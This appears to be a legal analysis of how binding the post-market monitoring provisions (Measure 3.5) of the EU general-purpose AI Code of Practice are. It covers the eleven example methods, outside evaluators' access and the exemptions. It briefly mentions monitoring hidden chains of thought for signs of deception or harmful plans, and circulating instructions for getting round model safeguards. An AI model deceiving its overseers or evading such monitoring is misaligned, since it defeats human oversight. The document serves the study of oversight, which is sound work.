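# How binding are the post-market monitoring measures in the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice?

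## The AI Act, the Code and the eleven monitoring methods

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of AI models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a company that has released a very capable model is to keep monitoring it while it remains available. The Measure lists eleven examples of how to do this, from collecting user feedback to paying outsiders who find flaws. It is hard to work out how far these methods bind anyone, mainly because they appear only in the Code, which, unlike the Act, is not law.

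### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has one set of rules for AI systems (finished products, such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications) and another for the general-purpose models on which companies build such products. The Council and the Parliament added the second set after the Commission made its proposal in 2021, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on the date originally set.

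Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the definitions of "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be incorporated into other products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they affect areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

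This standard shifts as models improve and is hard to apply directly, so Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass this threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The European Commission now describes the threshold as under review. If the Commission raises it, Measure 3.5 will probably no longer be addressed to some companies, even if its text stays the same.

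Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company or body that places it on the EU market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also, in brief, assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

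A company can place a model on the market without selling or licensing it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building the model into the company's own product and offering that product is normally enough. So a developer that offers only a chatbot, not the model itself, still counts as a provider with a model to monitor.

### Who wrote the Code, and when

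Independent experts drafted the eleven methods, not the Parliament or the Council. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which contains Measure 3.5. The chapter's third chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

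The experts published three drafts before the final version. By the European Commission's count, the process had over 1,400 participants, and the experts worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Model providers, who would later have to decide whether to sign, met the chairs in dedicated workshops as well as the general meetings, according to the Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text was planned for May 2025 at the latest but came out in July, three weeks before the duties it was meant to explain began to apply.

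The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Its Commitments state what the companies that sign (the Signatories) undertake to do, and the Measures under them specify how. Measure 3.5 belongs to Commitment 3, on analysing systemic risks.

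The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies and organisations as Signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

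| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains power to enforce those duties |
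| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet fine them for neglecting those duties. It had also promised to treat Signatories who were still implementing the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks later.

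Since then, some of the Commission's questions have been about what models did after release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed as a result. A company can only answer the first question if it was monitoring for incidents.

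The 2027 deadline gives older models two extra years to comply. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so the extension probably covers a shrinking share of the models people use.

### The eleven methods in plain words

Tests before release can show much of what a model can do, but they are much worse at predicting how millions of people will use it or how it will behave inside products its developer never saw. Monitoring is supposed to fill that gap. Under the Code, monitoring results feed into a Signatory's continuing risk assessment, and sufficiently bad results should lead to a fuller assessment or new safeguards.

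These are the methods that Samwald and colleagues list, with a note on what each could tell a provider about misuse or failure:

1. **Collecting feedback from end users.** This brings in errors and odd behaviour that ordinary users notice and dislike. It brings in very little about users who wanted something harmful and got it.
2. **Offering reporting channels, possibly anonymous ones.** These can produce tips from people who have seen misuse but would not put their name to a complaint, such as a colleague of the person responsible.
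3. **Providing forms for reporting incidents, including serious ones.** A form gets structured accounts of harm that has already happened. For AI systems, the Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
4. **Running bug bounties.** Outsiders earn a reward for showing how to defeat a safeguard, so the provider hears of a working attack from someone with a reason to disclose it.
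5. **Setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards.** Many testers with different ideas may find abilities or weaknesses that the provider's own tests missed.
6. **Talking often with affected stakeholders.** This is a way to hear about harm to people who never use the model, for instance the targets of fraud that someone else committed with it.
7. **Watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media.** Traces of misuse turn up there, such as malicious code that a model helped to write or instructions for getting round its safeguards.
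8. **Supporting scientific study of the model with outside researchers, civil society or regulators.** The evidence arrives slowly, but it can cover effects that no single complaint or log entry would reveal.
9. **Logging and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, with tools such as watermarks and metadata.** Logs are the most direct record of how people use a model. Watermarks can help to trace its output after it has left the provider's service.
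10. **Gathering information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and on incidents that follow from them.** This connects misuse to its consequences, so the provider learns which of its rules people break and what harm comes of it.
11. **Monitoring aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see.** The example in the text is a hidden chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It may contain signs of deception or of a harmful plan that the final answer does not.

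The methods differ in how hard they are to carry out and in who has to find the problem. A feedback button takes little work to add, while reading hidden reasoning at scale is a research programme. Feedback, reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties only work if somebody outside the company notices a problem and reports it, whereas the provider can look for problems itself in logs and chains of thought.

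How a company releases its model makes a difference too. If anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, the provider has no logs of that use and no view of the reasoning. It then has to lean on what surfaces in public, through forums, malware analysis, outside research and the like. (Measure 3.5 also contains a passage on giving independent evaluators free access to models. That is a separate provision and not one of the eleven.)

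### Three questions in one word

Published descriptions of the Code disagree on whether any of this is compulsory. The European Commission states that the Code "does not impose obligations". But *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on risks from AI), describes the Safety and Security Chapter as setting out "comprehensive obligations". Its summary of Measure 3.5 introduces the monitoring methods with "shall" and omits the drafters' word "examples". Readers would conclude from the Commission's page alone that a bug bounty is optional, but could easily conclude from the overview alone that it is compulsory.

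The question is difficult partly because "binding" can mean several things. For example, whether a Signatory whose model carries systemic risk has done anything wrong by not running a bug bounty may depend on which meaning is used.

This could be a question about what the text requires. Measure 3.5 states firmly what Signatories "will" do but also gives a list that it presents as examples, so readers have to work out how far the firm wording applies to the list. The answer does not depend on whether the Code has legal force.

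The question could also be what follows in law if the missing bug bounty did depart from the Code, which the company signed voluntarily. The European Commission's statements point in different directions. It denies that the Code imposes obligations, but it also writes that for those who adhere to the Code, enforcement will be "focused on monitoring their adherence to the Code", and it discusses when it would consider a Signatory to have broken its commitments. Samwald and colleagues add that even a Signatory that follows the Code fully does not have conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act.

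Article 55 of the Act applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Meta, for example, has made no promise about bug bounties or any other method in Measure 3.5, but if it places such a model on the EU market, it has a statutory duty to deal with systemic risk. The remaining question is whether that duty requires monitoring after release, and whether it could ever require one particular method.

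The answers need not agree. The Code could make bug bounties optional even if the Act required, for some unusual model, information that only a bounty was likely to produce. The Code could also require every Signatory to run a bounty, yet a company could skip it without legal consequences if it met its Article 55 duties another way.

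## What Measure 3.5 says, sentence by sentence

Almost every sentence of Measure 3.5 uses the verb "will". Signatories "will" monitor their models and "will" give outside evaluators access to them. "Will" also applies to the list of eleven methods, so the verb alone does not distinguish what a Signatory must do from what it may do, and the words after it matter more.

"Will" is firm wording, even though EU legislation would normally use "shall". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8, treats the verb as a requirement. Measure 8.1 opens with "Signatories will clearly define responsibilities", and the Commission's summary of the analysis describes this as something providers "are required" to do. A Signatory that ignores a "will" sentence is therefore no longer following the Code, though that does not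 settle whether it has also broken the law.

### The duty to monitor

The Measure begins: "Signatories will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". This monitoring has two purposes.

One purpose of monitoring is to find out whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, a Signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as a series of tiers based on what the model can do, and adds a safety margin. Monitoring has to gather information relevant to whether the risk "could be determined to not be acceptable". The word "could" sets a low bar. If a company judged its model acceptable partly because the model refuses to help with cyber attacks, a reliable way of getting round the refusals would be relevant information even if nobody had yet used it in an attack. If the company concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, if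 necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

The other purpose is to show whether the company needs to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined that explanation. Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds. Some are changes the company makes itself, such as further training or new tools for the model, which it will know about without monitoring. Others are serious incidents, near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but did not) and changes in how people use the model. A company that didn't monitor its model would rarely learn of these, and so would rarely have to update its report.

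Updating the report also takes a lot of work, because under Measure 1.2 the same grounds oblige the Signatory to redo its full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. If it changes the model deliberately, it has to finish this work before releasing the change. The wording is softer for grounds it discovers later, where it "should" complete the update within a reasonable time of becoming aware of them.

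Separately, a Signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. One exception is for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. A Signatory that relies on this exception needs some evidence that they have not changed, and monitoring is an obvious way to get it.

The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of monitoring open. It roughly means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the Measure sets no minimum number of staff, reports or logged conversations. The AI Office and the companies are still discussing what good monitoring involves. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an article from a digital-policy project, covers the 17 July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of Signatories that the AI Office chairs. At that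 meeting, the group's fourth, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and complement tests before release.

The second sentence of the Measure is weaker because it commits Signatories only to "use best efforts" to gather information through monitoring. The information is for each Signatory's estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. Measure 1.1 requires Signatories to include these estimates in their Safety and Security Frameworks, the standing documents on how they manage systemic risk. The estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions.

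The Code does not define "best efforts". On an ordinary reading, a company has to make a serious attempt but does not have to succeed. The drafters probably chose the weaker wording because the use of today's model is only indirect evidence of when a future model will reach the next tier.

### What the monitoring has to cover

The Measure then lists three things that monitoring "will" do. The first is to gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving users or making things up. Affordances are things its surroundings provide, such as access to a web browser, a payment system or more computing power. Effects are what happens in the world as a result.

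The company has to gather information of this type, but the "and/or" means it does not have to gather all four kinds for every risk. Leaving out effects altogether would be hard to justify, since they are what a company can learn least about from tests before release.

Another of the three requires a Signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its model to monitor the model inside those systems too. OpenAI, for example, would have to monitor its models in ChatGPT, not only their use by developers who connect to them directly. This is one of the more definite duties in the Measure, because the AI Office can easily check whether a company has such a system and whether its monitoring covers it.

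Measure 3.5 has no matching sentence about products that other companies build on the model. The Signatory may still need information about those products to assess the model's effects, but it can choose how to get it. A Signatory that only publishes its model for download, with no product of its own, has nothing to monitor under this point, though the general duty to monitor still applies.

### The eleven examples

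The remaining point is the only one that refers to the list. Monitoring will "take into account the exemplary methods listed below".

"Exemplary" here means "given as examples", since the next sentence introduces the methods as "examples of post-market monitoring methods". In everyday English the word often means "worth imitating", which would make the list closer to a recommendation. The list also has "and/or" before its last item, so a Signatory can use one method, several or all of them. Since they are examples, it can use others as well.

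It is less clear what taking the methods into account involves. The natural reading is that a Signatory has to consider them but can then decide against any of them. On this reading, a company meets the requirement if it considers a bug bounty but concludes that its own paid testers would find the same flaws sooner. A company that never considered a bounty would fall short even if the rest of its monitoring was excellent, which is a slightly odd result of a duty to consider.

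A stricter reading is possible. As the Measure is worded, the monitoring will take the methods into account, not the Signatory, so one could argue that the methods must affect what the company does. Elsewhere in the Chapter, the same phrase requires more than looking at something. Under Measure 3.4, for instance, Signatories estimate risk by taking into account at least the information they have gathered, and a company that read the information and then ignored it would hardly be doing that.

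Even if the monitoring as a whole had to reflect the list, as the stricter reading holds, the sentence would not require bug bounties or any other single method. Measure 9.1 also supports the natural reading, because it says that Signatories "will consider" the same methods.

A company may later have to show that it considered the listed methods. Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office on request how they have followed the Chapter. The overall choice of monitoring methods is probably a key decision. It is less clear whether each rejected method needs its own explanation, but a company with no record at all would struggle to show that it had considered the list.

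### Access for outside evaluators

The firmest duty in Measure 3.5 comes after the list. To support monitoring, Signatories "will provide" free access to their models for "an adequate number of independent external evaluators", and that access must be "adequate". Unless an exemption applies, a Signatory that considers providing this access but decides against it has departed from the Code.

The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that does not depend on the Signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. A contractor whose business depends on the Signatory would presumably not qualify.

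Samwald and colleagues specify what the evaluators get to see:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, along with its chains of thought if these are available

The last item will probably be the most sensitive for companies. The drafters' example is a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful instructions. If evaluators test only the public version and it refuses, they learn only that the safeguards held up against their particular attempts. With the less protected version, they can directly measure what an attacker who found a better method could get out of the model.

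The company can choose how to give access. It may let evaluators send requests over the internet, bring them to its premises, supply hardware or publish the model for download, as appropriate.

The Measure uses the word "adequate" twice and gives no figure for the number of evaluators or the amount of access. Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", so outsiders should at least be able to find out how to qualify. The criteria, security measures and number of evaluators can differ between the kinds of access. A Signatory could therefore let a fairly large group examine the public version and only a few people examine the helpful-only version.

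The AI Office has started to work out who should count as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) reports on a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations, at which the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The AI Office describes the result as its current views, which may change. A scoring system could help a Signatory decide which applicants to accept, but it would not specify how many to accept.

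These evaluators also differ from the ones who test a model before release. Under Appendix 3.5, Signatories must ensure that qualified outsiders carry out evaluations, but a company that searches early and finds nobody suitable can go ahead without them. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Measure 3.5 has no exception for a failed search, but it only requires access, so a company meets this requirement even if the evaluators never publish anything.

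### Protection for the evaluators

Access would be much less useful if the company could punish evaluators for their findings or withhold them. The Measure addresses this in three ways.

The company may look at, store and analyse the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. In particular, it may not train its models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could train a model to do well on those specific tests, and the results would show little about how safe the model was in general.

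Signatories also "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and blocking an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. This protection depends on the evaluators' own conduct:

- They must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They must not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they must collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.
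- They must not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure under a policy agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
- They must follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last of these conditions is formally about what evaluators must do, but it also limits how long the company can delay publication. The company's disclosure procedure has to specify that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

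Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, welcomed the monitoring provisions. It also asked for more detailed guidance on external evaluation before and after release, including "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators". Only the Signatory promises not to retaliate, so the promise doesn't protect an evaluator from anyone else, such as a user whose private data turned up in a test.

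### The exemption for similarly safe models

A Signatory does not have to give outside evaluators this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model with regard to the same risk. Appendix 2 sets out how to make the comparison.

Suppose a company has put its leading model through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report. It then releases a smaller, cheaper model. The leading model can serve as the "safe reference model", provided that there are no other reasonable grounds to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The smaller model qualifies for the exemption if three things are true:

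1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The smaller model scores no higher than the leading one on any of the relevant benchmarks (standard tests), apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

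The company must also leave a margin for uncertainty, such as possible errors in the benchmark scores, and justify the comparison in the Model Report. The AI Office can therefore see when and why a company relies on the exemption.

In practice this should make access mostly compulsory for each company's leading models. A new leading model will usually beat its predecessors on relevant benchmarks and so fail to meet the second condition, while cheaper versions will often meet it. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt for biological weapons and still need outside evaluators for cyber attacks.

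The reference model can belong to another company, but the Signatory must know enough about it. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It assumes this about another company's model only if the Signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). A Signatory therefore can't rely on this assumption for a competitor's closed model that is available only through a chatbot.

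A model that was on the market before the Code came out can be a reference model without having gone through the full assessment. The other conditions still apply, and such models are now well behind the most capable ones, so this exemption mainly helps companies releasing much weaker models.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are not acceptable. The Signatory then has six months to find another reference model or to do what it had been exempt from doing.

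The exemption in Measure 3.5 covers only access for outside evaluators. The company still has to monitor the model. Under Measure 7.6, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

### Monitoring in the rest of the Chapter

The rest of the Chapter makes it hard for a Signatory to argue that the appropriate amount of monitoring for its model is none. Commitment 3 makes monitoring one of the five elements of analysing each systemic risk. Under Measure 1.2, Signatories "will continuously" assess risk over the model's whole life, partly by conducting post-market monitoring. The same passage lets Signatories choose suitable trigger points for their lighter tests, such as a date or an amount of computing power. It has no trigger points for monitoring, which runs from when the model goes on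 the market until the Signatory retires it.

Signatories also "will consider" the eleven methods when keeping track of serious incidents, under Measure 9.1. That measure adds two duties that go beyond considering. Signatories will review other sources, "such as police and media reports", social media posts, research and databases of past incidents. They will also make it easier for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels if these are available.

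Some of this overlaps with the list. Watching social media is only an example in Measure 3.5 and again in Measure 9.1, where it follows "such as". Measure 9.1 still requires a Signatory to review at least some other sources. The Signatory does not clearly have to create a new reporting channel, but it must tell people about the ones that exist.

Companies have a practical reason to collect information before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues point out in a recital that the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company hears of the incident. Under Measure 9.2, the company's incident report must include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably assume are connected to the incident. Measure 3.5 lets a company choose a method other than keeping logs, but a company without logs might have little to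 put in that part of the report.

The table sorts these provisions by their wording. It also includes the last sentence of Measure 3.5, an offer of help to smaller companies.

| Provision | Verb | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure 3.5** | | |
| Monitor to check whether risk is acceptable and whether the Model Report needs updating | will conduct | Firm, but the amount and methods must be "appropriate" |
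| Monitor to inform forecasts of higher risk tiers | will use best efforts | Duty to try |
| Gather information on capabilities, propensities, affordances and/or effects | will gather | Firm, with some choice among the four |
| The eleven listed methods | will take into account | Duty to consider them, with no duty to use any particular one |
| Monitor the model inside the Signatory's own AI systems | will include | Firm if the Signatory has such systems |
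| Free access for independent external evaluators | will provide | Firm, but only an "adequate" amount; similarly safe or safer models are exempt |
| Criteria for choosing evaluators | will publish | Firm |
| Use of evaluators' results | will only access, store and/or analyse | Restriction to assessing and reducing systemic risk |
| Retaliation against evaluators | will not take | Prohibition, if the evaluators meet the conditions |
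| Delay to publication of findings | cannot delay or block | Limit of 30 business days, except in exceptional cases |
| Help for smaller Signatories | may contact | Option |
| **Measure 1.2** | | |
| Assess risk throughout the model's life, including by monitoring | will continuously assess | Firm |
| **Measure 9.1** | | |
| The eleven listed methods, for tracking serious incidents | will consider | Duty to consider them |
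| Other sources of information on incidents | will review | Firm, but the named sources are examples |
| Incident reports from third parties | will facilitate | Firm |

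## Can an example become an obligation?

Measure 3.5 does not require any of the eleven methods by name. A Signatory could still have to use one, because its monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate" and the Code's glossary gives that word a demanding definition. How likely this is depends on how much weight the definition is given, since the Code plainly calls the methods examples.

### The case for treating the methods as options

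The permissive reading is short:

1. Measure 3.5 introduces the methods as examples and joins them with "and/or".
2. It only tells Signatories to take the methods into account, which a company can do without adopting any.
3. Recital (f), one of the statements of principle at the start of the Chapter, envisages that providers may get equally good results by other means.
4. So a Signatory can choose any mix of methods, on the list or off it.

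Recital (f) covers providers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient alternatives. Signatories recognise that such innovations advance the state of the art and that others should consider adopting them. That recognition would make little sense if the Code allowed only the methods it lists.

Under the recital, though, the provider must be able to demonstrate that the outcome is equal or better. This is hard for monitoring because nobody knows how much misuse there was to find. A company that replaces its bug bounty with a team of paid testers can count the flaws that each found, but it learns little from the counts about the flaws that both missed.

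The alternative presumably has to be equal to what a careful provider would otherwise have done, which for monitoring probably means some of the methods on the list.

### The case for an indirect duty

The demanding reading starts from the glossary that Samwald and colleagues attached to the Chapter:

1. A Signatory's monitoring must be appropriate.
2. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still.
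3. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at any given time. The "state of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice.
4. The definition of "appropriate" therefore leaves no room for monitoring that falls short of best practice.
5. Some of the eleven methods are best practice, or will be.
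6. A Signatory that leaves out such a method and has nothing as good in its place is not monitoring appropriately.

If this is right, a bug bounty could be optional one year and expected the next without anyone changing the Code.

Two recitals support the argument. In recital (a), Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Few companies could do so for one of the world's most capable models. Recital (i) requires every Measure to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and describes this kind of purposive interpretation as "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. Recital (i) would therefore count against a company that relied on the words "and/or" to defend monitoring that could not detect a risk the company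 had itself identified.

Premise 4 is the weakest. The clause about best practice and the state of the art begins with "whether", and may only mean that the company's method doesn't matter so long as the result is suitable and necessary. An old-fashioned method that achieves this would then be appropriate. Recital (a) fits this reading, since "often" implies that something less will sometimes be enough.

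The word "necessary" can also help companies. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a proportionate measure as suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. This resembles the usual proportionality test in EU law, under which a measure isn't necessary if a less burdensome one would work as well. The glossary uses two of these elements, suitable and necessary, to define "appropriate". A Signatory could therefore argue that a public leaderboard is not necessary, and so not part of appropriate monitoring, because its logs already provide the information needed.

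Premise 5 is a question of fact, and the answer depends partly on what companies do, so the standard is somewhat circular. If hardly any provider accepts community leaderboards as a good way to monitor, leaderboards are not best practice, and each company's reluctance helps to excuse the others. The state of the art is less circular because outside researchers can advance it without the providers' agreement.

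Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion lets a company leave out a listed method if it has something as good. The company must achieve a certain quality of monitoring, which may sometimes require a listed method. For a company that monitors seriously, the two readings will usually lead to the same result. They differ when a company does much less than its competitors and points to the word "examples" to justify it.

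#### Records and written plans

Measure 10.1 gives the demanding reading some further support. If Signatories rely on a best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure to follow the Chapter, they must keep track of "justifications for choices" of that measure. It would be odd to require justifications if any choice were good enough.

However, this part of Measure 10.1 covers only the methods a company relies on. The Code does not require a company to justify deciding against one of the eleven monitoring methods, although it does require reasons for some other omissions. If no outside evaluator tested a model before release, the company has to justify this in its Model Report, along with any departure from the listed security measures.

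A Signatory can also bind itself to a method through its own Framework. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework describes the Signatory's existing and planned processes for assessing risk, and under Measure 1.2 the Signatory "will implement" them. If it writes a bug bounty into the Framework, it has to run one for as long as the Framework includes it. It can remove the bounty, but it must record how and why it changed the Framework. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed the Framework and give reasons for any lapse.

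This probably gives cautious lawyers a reason to describe monitoring vaguely. The Framework only has to include a "high-level description", so a company could commit to collecting reports from outsiders without saying it will pay for them.

### How the Code's other lists work

The Chapter contains many lists, and the drafters introduced them in different ways. The table puts the main formulas in rough order of strength.

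| Formula | Example | Effect on the listed items |
|---|---|---|
| "including" or "will include" | Resources for staff who manage risk (Measure 8.2) | All are required, and more may be |
| Required unless the company implements an alternative | Security measures (Measure 6.2) | Use each one, or something else that achieves the same objective |
| "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company does all of them | Responsibilities for managing risk (Measure 8.1) | Optional, but doing all of them is enough |
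| "using methods such as" | Information that does not depend on a particular model (Measure 3.1) | Use methods of this kind, with a free choice among them |
| "take into account the exemplary methods" | Post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) | Consider them |
| "Examples ... are" | Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Illustration only |

The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, to which further items may be added. It also covers grammatical variations of the words it defines, so "include" presumably works the same way. If Measure 3.5 had told Signatories to use methods "including" the eleven it lists, all eleven would have been compulsory. The drafters used weaker wording for the methods, though they wrote in the next point of the same sentence that monitoring "will include" the model inside the Signatory's own AI systems.

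The drafters made a similar choice in Measure 3.2, on testing models. It requires open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody expected, but lists benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking the model to find weaknesses) and other methods only as examples. So the drafters knew how to make one method compulsory, and did not do this for any of the eleven.

Under Measure 6.2, a company that departs from a listed security measure must replace it with something that achieves the same objective, which is roughly the rule that the demanding reading requires. The rule works because Appendix 4 states an objective for each measure. Multi-factor authentication, for instance, is meant to prevent unauthorised access to the company's network, so one can ask whether a substitute does this equally well. Measure 3.5, however, states purposes only for monitoring as a whole, not for individual methods,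 so one couldn't tell from the text what a replacement for a leaderboard would have to achieve.

The lack of a "presumed to be fulfilled" clause for monitoring is bad for companies. Under Measure 8.1, a company that assigns responsibilities in the way described can be confident that it has done enough, as long as the assignment is appropriate for its risks. A company that adopts all eleven monitoring methods has no such assurance, because it might run them badly or its model might pose a risk that none of them would reveal.

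Measure 3.5 is still a little stronger than Measure 5.1 because it instructs Signatories to take its example monitoring methods into account. Measure 5.1 gives examples of safety mitigations but does not require Signatories to do anything with them. If the drafters had only wanted to illustrate monitoring, they could have left the instruction out of Measure 3.5 as well.

The quality standards within Commitment 3 differ as well. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test models, to model how harm could come about, and to estimate its probability and severity, but monitoring only has to be appropriate. The list of monitoring methods uses the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" only for tools that trace a model's inputs and outputs. It is therefore hard to argue from recital (a) that monitoring must always be state-of-the-art, since the drafters would then have had no reason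 to set different standards for monitoring and testing.

The absence of the "presumed to be fulfilled" clause from the monitoring provision may only reflect different drafting habits. One can usually infer quite a lot from an omission when the same people wrote both passages, but separate working groups prepared the parts of the Chapter on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and this clause is about governance. The comparisons within Commitment 3 are better evidence, and so is the definition of "including", which applies to the whole Chapter.

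### What the drafters changed

The monitoring provision became more specific over successive drafts, then looser again. In November 2024 the drafters proposed that Signatories monitor their models after release, but left the mechanisms largely open. They suggested a few methods for models that anyone can download, such as looking for evidence of how people were using them, and asked for other ideas.

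The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, was much more numerical and included key performance indicators, or measurable targets. For example, Signatories would re-run all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those relevant to lower tiers. The monitoring provision also had indicators.

That draft also prescribed particular ways of getting information. A company that did not build its model into its own products would have had to enforce its licensing terms so that licensees tested the model in theirs. Providers of open-source models would have had to keep monitoring a model even after retiring it, but under the final Code monitoring stops at retirement.

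In March 2025 the drafters removed the indicators, which they considered inflexible and easy to game. They also added a note to the monitoring provision explaining that there was "no general requirement to use specific techniques, such as logging or licensing". According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Signatories were to "pick and choose from suitable methods" based on their capabilities, their business model and the risk. This is the drafters' clearest statement on whether the methods are optional.

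The March text itself was slightly stricter than the note. Signatories had to consider "a variety of suitable methods", of which it listed ten, but they also had two specific duties that were separate from the list:

- to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the serious incidents that followed
- for closed models, to collect information about relevant aspects that outsiders could not see, such as hidden chains of thought

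The final Code lists these methods as its tenth and eleventh examples. A company that never examined its model's hidden reasoning would have departed from the March draft. Under the final text, it departs from Measure 3.5 only if its monitoring is inadequate without that examination. The change is hard to explain unless the drafters meant the methods to be optional.

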